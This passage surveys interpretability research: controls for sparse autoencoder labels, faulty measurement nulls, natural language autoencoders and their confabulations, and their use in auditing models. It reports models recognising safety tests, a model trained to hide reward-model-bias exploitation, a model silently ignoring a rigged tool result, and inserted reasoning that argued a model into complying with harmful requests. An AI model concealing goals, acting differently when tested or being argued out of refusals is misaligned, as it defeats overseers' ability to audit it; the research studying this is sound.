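Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of those models. The first was the model before training. In the second, they redrew all the weights, including the embeddings, at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a stricter control, they ran the trained models but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

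They took 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the labels, and scored them by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. Labels from trained and randomised networks scored similarly in many of the models and layers, while labels from the noise control scored far lower. The score also did not reflect the quality of the SAE. In Pythia 1B, a very small dictionary with four active features per token reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about as well.

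The features themselves help explain the similar scores. In the printed examples from one randomised network, a feature was active only on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for people or things that possess or have authority over something. Other features were active only on "tasks" or "small". To measure how common this was, Heap and colleagues calculated

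$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples. $H$ is zero if the feature is active on a single token. It rose in the later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones. The largest trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. In its randomised versions, labels tended to score worse the more varied the tokens were.

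Critics had expected this result. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, and another blamed the evaluation method rather than SAEs. Bricken and colleagues ran a control in 2023, also quoted in the thread, on a small network with random weights. They found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues largely agree. In an early version of their paper, they suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a network has learned, but in a later version they claim only that a high average label score is not enough to show that features reflect learned computation.

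These replies are a better defence of SAEs than of the scores. If people have to inspect the features to tell a trained network from a random one, a high average score cannot be evidence that a dictionary contains learned concepts.

### Structure that comes from the text

A random network is not as empty as a dead salmon's mind, because its activations still carry information about the text. Suppose an embedding is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of properties of the token and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random table of weights $W$ gives

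$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The sparse list is the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE may still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. They leave open which explanation matters more.

A positive reading in a random network can therefore be true. The label "the word 'small'" correctly describes when such a feature is active. But a similar label in a trained network doesn't show that training produced the feature. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the embeddings. They recommend looking at how much better the trained network does than the randomised one.

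### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In two versions, they froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random starting values. In a third, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, a judge given the feature labels correctly sorted 90% of test passages for a fully trained SAE and 88% for the third version. The third version also matched the trained SAE at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there.

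The third version still learns a great deal, so that comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Its encoder trains freely, and each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a turn of 37 degrees towards a concept is a large change. The versions with fully random parts did worse. In one comparison, they explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

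They also ran a *positive control*, in which the structure is known to be present. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well and still miss most of the concepts in them, especially rare ones such as deception.

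### What a control can settle about a label

Suppose a feature's label, "deception", scores 0.85 and labels from a randomised network average 0.84. The score gives no reason to think that the model learned a concept of deception. The model may still have learned one, since the feature might respond to deception in many wordings, while features in the randomised network respond to single words such as "lied".

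A researcher could also search the randomised network's dictionary for a feature that is active on the same passages. If she finds one, the dictionary can pick out those passages without anything the layers learned. If she doesn't, training probably contributed something, although she would have to allow for features that disappear when only the random seed changes.

A label that scores well above the null may still be wrong, because a rival label such as "going back on one's word" could also score above the null.

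A claim about the feature's causal role needs a different control, such as steering with random directions of the same length. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a result that failed this control. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for harmfulness had flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. In a later test with matched lengths, that direction flipped none of the borderline cases, while some of the 20 random directions flipped well over half of them.

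### Faulty instruments and faulty nulls

Reblitz-Richardson also documents six measurements that produced a plausible but misleading number or pattern. They come from a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests and make moral judgements.

One instrument measured how much of a direction lies within the space spanned by three moral directions. At the token where the model OLMo-3 settles whether to refuse, a low value for the refusal direction would have suggested that refusal has little to do with morality. But a direction had to score above 0.557 to stand out from random ones, and even known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47. The cause was the small number of dimensions in use at that token, which one can estimate with the *participation ratio*

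$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal direction. It was 14.7, although the activations contain thousands of numbers. In so few dimensions, random directions overlap considerably with any three-dimensional space. The warning sign is a positive control that does not beat the null.

The null can also be faulty. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single number in the activation accounted for 59% of the variance, so the random directions nearly all pointed the same way. A real pair of directions needed a similarity of 0.995 to stand out from them, which almost none could reach. A null close to its maximum indicates this fault. Rescaling every number to the same spread usually fixes it, but in one case this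 repair and another gave opposite verdicts. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the prompt format or the token position instead of trying further repairs.

A similar imbalance in Llama 3.1 caused a false alarm. One number accounted for 32% of the variance, which seemed to cast doubt on every measurement of directions in that model. But that figure came from tokens in the body of the request, while the directions were measured at the token where the model decides. There, rescaling lowered the null only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.114.

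Another calculation split the activation's projection onto the refusal direction into contributions from the components of OLMo-3 that write to it. The contributions should have added up to the actual value, but their sum was 3.05 times as large because the calculation left out a rescaling step that this model applies after each component. The error passed an automatic check that only required the sum to be at least 0.90 of the actual value. With the missing step included, the sum was 0.9999 of the actual value.

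Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning before the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Incriminating reasoning made the model refuse harmless requests, but reasoning that excused harmful requests changed none of seven refusals. With a series of increasingly strong excuses, however, the model complied with six out of ten harmful requests, so it could be argued out of refusing as well as into it. The first test had used harmful requests that the model refused very firmly. Its calculated uncertainty of zero should also have been a warning, since zero successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%.

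The last case compared the effects of adding and removing harmful content in Llama and OLMo. At layer 16, the models differed by 1.03 on a measure of the asymmetry between these effects, which made Llama's refusals look hard to reverse. At layer 12, the difference was only 0.26. Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama's refusals at layers 8, 12 and 14, but not at layer 16. This showed that Llama's answer was already determined by then, so the layer 16 measurement came too late.

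Each failure comes from only one or two of the programme's four models, and the collection includes only errors that someone noticed. One of these errors appeared in an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. After a correction for the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about two. The error went unnoticed through many readings and was found in a fresh rereading after publication.

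## Reading activations as free text

A feature's coefficient and its label come from separate steps, so researchers can check one without the other. Newer methods merge these steps by having a language model describe an activation directly in sentences. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known of these methods, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA needs no dictionary or top-activating examples, and anyone can read its output. But each sentence may mix what the activation contains with what the language model made up.

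### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Researchers give it a fixed prompt to describe a vector, replacing the embedding of one placeholder token with the activation. It then writes four or five short passages, together called the explanation. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original one.

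Training tries to make the estimate accurate. If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the explanation and $R(z)$ is the estimate, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first, because it wasn't trained on activations in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 as a warm start. They show Claude a snippet of text and ask it to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude has no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

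In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each explanation $z$ receives the reward $-\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2$. Training makes higher-reward explanations more likely, and the reconstructor learns from the same texts. The reward does not require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

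The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

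The two models could achieve this with a private code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

Each explanation can take up to about 500 tokens to generate, so researchers usually choose a few positions to explain. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million explanations to find out how much this choice matters. In transcripts with a malicious instruction hidden in a user's data, explanations were about the attack 13 to 66 times as often at positions inside the instruction as outside it. On three of four datasets, reading only the 5% of positions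 picked by a rule based on the conversation's layout turned up a relevant explanation almost as often as reading all of them. However, they fitted the rule to labelled transcripts in which the threat was always in a similar part of the conversation, so it may not help with an unfamiliar kind of threat.

### Asking questions about an activation

*Activation oracles* instead let a researcher ask a specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. An oracle is a language model trained on pairs of activations and questions with known answers. For example, if an instruction early in a conversation tells a model to construct a logical paradox, the people preparing the data know what the model's later activations should contain.

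An NLA doesn't need known answers, and its explanations can mention things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the point where the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation. They also argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence than an answer, because an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess from the question alone.

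They trained their own oracles and found them unreliable. Simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation involving memorable brand names. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so others may do better.

### How many of the claims are true

A *confabulation* is a fluent claim that is false or has no support in the activation. Researchers can't directly check whether an activation supports a claim, so they check claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had a smaller Claude model extract and judge each claim. Claims about themes held up more often than claims about details. For instance, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records cited a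 chronicle called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" that the text did not mention. Researchers who later retrained an NLA reported that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes held up, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, as expected if the reconstructor relied on true claims. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. But the pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. A claim made at the last token of a text was more likely to be true if it also appeared in explanations of the preceding tokens. However, neighbouring activations share most of their context and go through the same verbalizer, so a systematic mistake could recur too.

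Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected false claims to become rarer during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got a worse result when they retrained NLAs on three open models. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation of it contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

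Yet the explanations contained a lot of information. A judge model that read only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts that call for opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, a text's own explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the explanation of the other text did. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the ratio rose to between three and eleven. An explanation can therefore become more informative and less truthful at the same time. For example, the three false surnames all contain the letters "ell", like the real one.

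These rates may overstate the errors, because an activation can contain information that is not in the text. If a model is planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", an explanation that mentions a rabbit is correct, but a judge who checks it against the text so far would call it unsupported. The wrong surnames are harder to explain this way. The rates also leave out claims about what the model intends or believes, which researchers cannot check against the text.

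### Starting from false descriptions

Since training begins with Claude's guesses, an NLA might largely repeat the kind of thing Claude would guess. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this by changing the guesses and retraining NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Lek and colleagues cite this experiment.

They first added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it in the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, and it takes up some of the limited length. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, nearly all traces of it disappeared too.

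The researchers then asked Claude for descriptions that were related to each text but false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. The final NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well:

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
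| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

One possible reason is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few correct words. Even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67. Another is that false claims can still indicate the topic. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and railways for texts about medicine, the reconstructor can learn which topic each invention goes with.

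The experiment shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE while almost everything it writes about the text is false. The experiment doesn't show how much a large NLA depends on its warm start, because it used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training setup for that model. Even with ordinary summaries, that model's NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61.

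### Identifying an activation and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld offer a general reason for this. Reconstruction rewards an explanation for identifying which activation it came from, and an explanation can do so without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine an explanation that lists apologetic words which activate the state, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of the activation space. The remark about bad news is a claim about the state's role, and someone could replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The reward depends on the text only through $R(z)$, so for two explanations $z$ and $z'$,

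$$R(z) = R(z') \;\Rightarrow\; \|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|^2 = \|\mathbf{h}-R(z')\|^2$$

even if one is true and the other false. An intervention could tell them apart, because only one correctly predicts what the model will do when the state changes. In the Dallas case, the swap to California was a test of this kind.

Words about a state's role may still affect reconstruction. If an activation does encode a plan to soften bad news, mentioning the plan could bring the estimate closer. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the reward is for moving the estimate in the right direction, which a false claim with similar wording could also do. The disagreement is therefore about how often the text that reconstructs best is also true. The deletion experiment suggests some connection, since true claims mattered more on average. Šekrst and Geld reply that related false claims also mattered more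 than unrelated ones, as expected if reconstruction depends on closeness to the subject rather than truth. The experiment deleted only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning a state's role.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft dated October 2026, tests the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The reconstructor from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B turns each candidate explanation into an estimate of the activation, and the test selects the candidate whose estimate is closest to the real one. It selected the original explanation over those written for other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the original with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it selected the original only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of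 47% to 73% that includes chance.

Denamganaï also measured angles between activations to find out why. The reconstructor's estimate was typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moved the estimate by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for such small angles, the new error is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

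degrees, so the false claim cost only 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim cost 1.78 degrees on average. The reconstructor therefore penalised a change of wording far more than a change from true to false.

Denamganaï assumes that the original explanations are true, which weakens the comparison. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted. If that also holds for these conversations, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising. The angles are less affected, since they show how little a single word affects the reconstructor's output whether or not the original claim was true. The experiment covers only 35 conversations and only claims about the text.

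### Editing an explanation to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used explanations for interventions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote that explanation by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation:

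$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\|R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the estimate from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

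The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the token that closes the formula, and added the resulting direction to the activation there. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

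Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had announced a penalty for even numbers. On that reading, the experiment shows that a state at this token influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

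Both edits test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. The direction comes from the difference between two texts, so it could work even if the original explanation misdescribed the activation. Researchers could check this by making the same edit to an explanation of a different activation. If the resulting direction worked just as well, the edit's success would be only weak evidence that the original explanation was accurate.

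### Whether the verbalizer only rewrites the input

A verbalizer may also do well by inferring the text the model was reading and describing it. Torrielli and colleagues call this *text inversion*, and it is the usual objection to methods that turn activations into sentences. Such an explanation could be entirely accurate and still useless to an auditor who already has the transcript.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. They argue that an NLA can't copy everything, because an explanation is shorter than many of the texts. An explanation could still summarize the input, though. Their tests of how informative explanations are can't rule that out, since they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all of them. An NLA was also often no better as a starting point for activation oracles than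 a simpler model trained to reproduce the text before an activation.

Torrielli and colleagues provide stronger evidence that verbalizers do more than this. They used three copies of each of four open models, with each copy fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word (moon, ship or snow) without stating it. The three copies of a model read identical prompts that contained none of the words. The verbalizer, trained only on the original model, named a copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions in these prompts and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the different answers must have come from the activations.

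In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), the verbalizers received vectors that no text had produced. The researchers combined the activations of three words, as in

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{king}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{man}} + \mathbf{h}_{\text{woman}}$$

and checked whether the explanation contained the fourth word of the analogy, here "queen". With activations taken at the words themselves, it did so 80 to 87% of the time across four models, and it almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The added words can't fully account for this, because explanations that mentioned neither of them contained the target word even more often. Blasi Núñez and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether explanations follow the arithmetic of activations, but it also counts against text inversion, since there was no passage to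 recover.

But a verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. It might find something royal and something female in the combined vector and infer "queen" on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most about this kind of inference, because a verbalizer could describe structure that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE's encoder does a much simpler calculation and is less able to make such inferences. These experiments also don't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection about roles, because naming a secret word only requires identifying it.

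### Checking explanations by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use explanations to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods, rather than asking readers to trust an explanation because its FVE is high. For example, the mentions of Russian made them suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

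In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Unlike the account of the calculation, this reading of "deception" remains an interpretation.

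They also advise reading explanations for recurring themes instead of individual details. The error rates justify this for claims about the text, but the accuracy test did not cover claims about the model's own conduct, and a theme such as "deception" can be one of those claims. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for the hidden goals and unspoken suspicions that auditors most want to find.

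To address this, they suggest editing only the clause about a state's role and running the explanation through the reconstructor again. If the estimate doesn't change, the FVE doesn't support that clause. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two estimates and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. This would take little effort once an NLA exists, although the weaker reading of the reward experiment would also apply to the result.

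### Rewarding more than a single estimate

Lek and colleagues try to improve the explanations themselves by changing the reward. In a standard NLA, the reconstructor gives one estimate for each explanation. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of all the activations that an explanation could describe, the smallest expected error for an estimate of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|$$

so any information that leaves the average unchanged earns nothing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that amounts to "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the other two still average to (0, 0). The best possible error is 2 with or without the explanation.

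Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it could have come from either. The word "horizontal" in the explanation identifies which one, so the explanation is now rewarded. Training repeats this at many levels of noise.

Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims than the standard method's in all three models that Lek and colleagues tested, and they were about as useful for answering questions about the text.

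| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers about the text, standard NLA | Correct answers about the text, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. Even in the best case, three claims in five were unsupported. The new reward still depends only on predicting the activation, so the mathematical argument explains why it can favour more informative text, but not why that text should be more truthful. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the improvement.

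Denamganaï proposes rewarding truth more directly, by training NLAs to separate true explanations from closely matched false ones. Researchers can create such pairs for claims about a text by changing a word and checking the transcript. They would need another way to know which claims about a model's plans or beliefs are true before they could create pairs for those.

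## Reporting a readout and deciding how far to rely on it

Auditors often care most about what a model believes or plans, but no record exists to check a readout of those beliefs or plans against. The evidence is indirect, such as whether the readout changes when the belief should change. How far anyone can rely on the readout depends on how strong that evidence is and on how much the auditors claim in the written finding.

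### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would with real users. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model could also recognise one without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to retire it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But explanations from its NLA included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

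Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such observations into a measure. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation at each one, and had an automated grader judge whether the explanation showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one of the 50. The grader had to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness because it names a benchmark, while "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

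That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because one false alarm is enough to flag a whole transcript. If the grader wrongly flags a share $\varepsilon$ of explanations, and its errors are independent, it flags an innocent transcript with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{50}$$

which is 78% for an error rate of 3% and 5% for an error rate of 0.1%. The researchers therefore needed transcripts from real use as a control. Of 50 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the measure flagged two, or 4%. False alarms on such text must therefore be much rarer than 3% per explanation. Both flagged transcripts turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

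The researchers then applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which the model mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. But that figure comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and a result slightly above 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use.

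The comparison with real use was one of three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects a test. In another, steering, the researchers took the difference between the activations on a prompt telling the model it was being tested and those on a matched prompt, and added it at every layer. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the verbalizer may have read activations that still contained the added vector and simply described what the researchers had put there.

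For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

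### What the word "belief" adds

All three manipulations moved the measure as predicted, which is one part of construct validity. The measure should also stay the same when only something similar to the belief changes, and the evidence for that is weaker. The two flagged Claude Code conversations were real work about evaluations, so the measure can respond to talk about tests even when the model is not being tested. An explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of hard science questions) also counted as awareness, but a model can recognise the style without concluding that it is in a test.

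To answer the objection by Šekrst and Geld that the state might only track how artificial a prompt looks, researchers could use prompts on which the possibilities predict different readings:

| Prompt | Belief in being tested | Artificial-looking prompts | Talk about tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student pastes in an exam-style question and explains that it is homework. | Low | High | Low |
| A natural message from a lab follows a credible notice that this is a test. | High | Low | High |
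| A developer asks for help with designing an evaluation. | Low | Low | High |

Calling the state a "belief" also implies that the model uses it to decide what to do. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude Opus 4.6*, provides some evidence for this. When Anthropic inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, in particular cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. This could mean that the model would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. It could also mean that the model detects misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz remarks that it should not be hard to find out which is true. The representations affect behaviour on either reading, but they need not amount to a belief.

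Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that the measure is not *calibrated*, meaning that its values can't be read as probabilities. Flagging 20% of transcripts does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The value depends on how many tokens they sample. If awareness shows up in 1% of explanations, checking 50 tokens per transcript flags 39% of transcripts, while checking 10 flags only 10%. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model expressed awareness in writing. This is partly because random sampling easily misses a short remark in a response of several thousand tokens. But even explanations at tokens right next to such remarks showed no awareness, so sampling is not the only cause.

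They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. The results support saying that some internal state of Opus 4.6 differs between several evaluations and ordinary use, and that its NLA often describes this state as awareness of a test. Saying that Opus 4.6 believes it is in a test goes further, because it selects one of several explanations that fit the results.

### An audit with a planted answer

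Researchers can get around the missing record by deliberately training a flaw into a model, so that they know what an auditor should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had prepared in this way. That team first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing this.

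An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with various sets of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They provided features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, and it added nothing when agents could search the documents about the fictional study directly.

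The scoring complicates the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using a rubric that the researchers had extended to credit evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the rubric until the grades matched their own on 22 reports and then froze it, so agreement on those reports is not an independent test. An agent could also succeed by citing explanations that describe the model's behaviour as reward-model bias. This is reasonable when the bias is known to be there, but in an ordinary audit it would mean accepting the readout as proof of its own accuracy.

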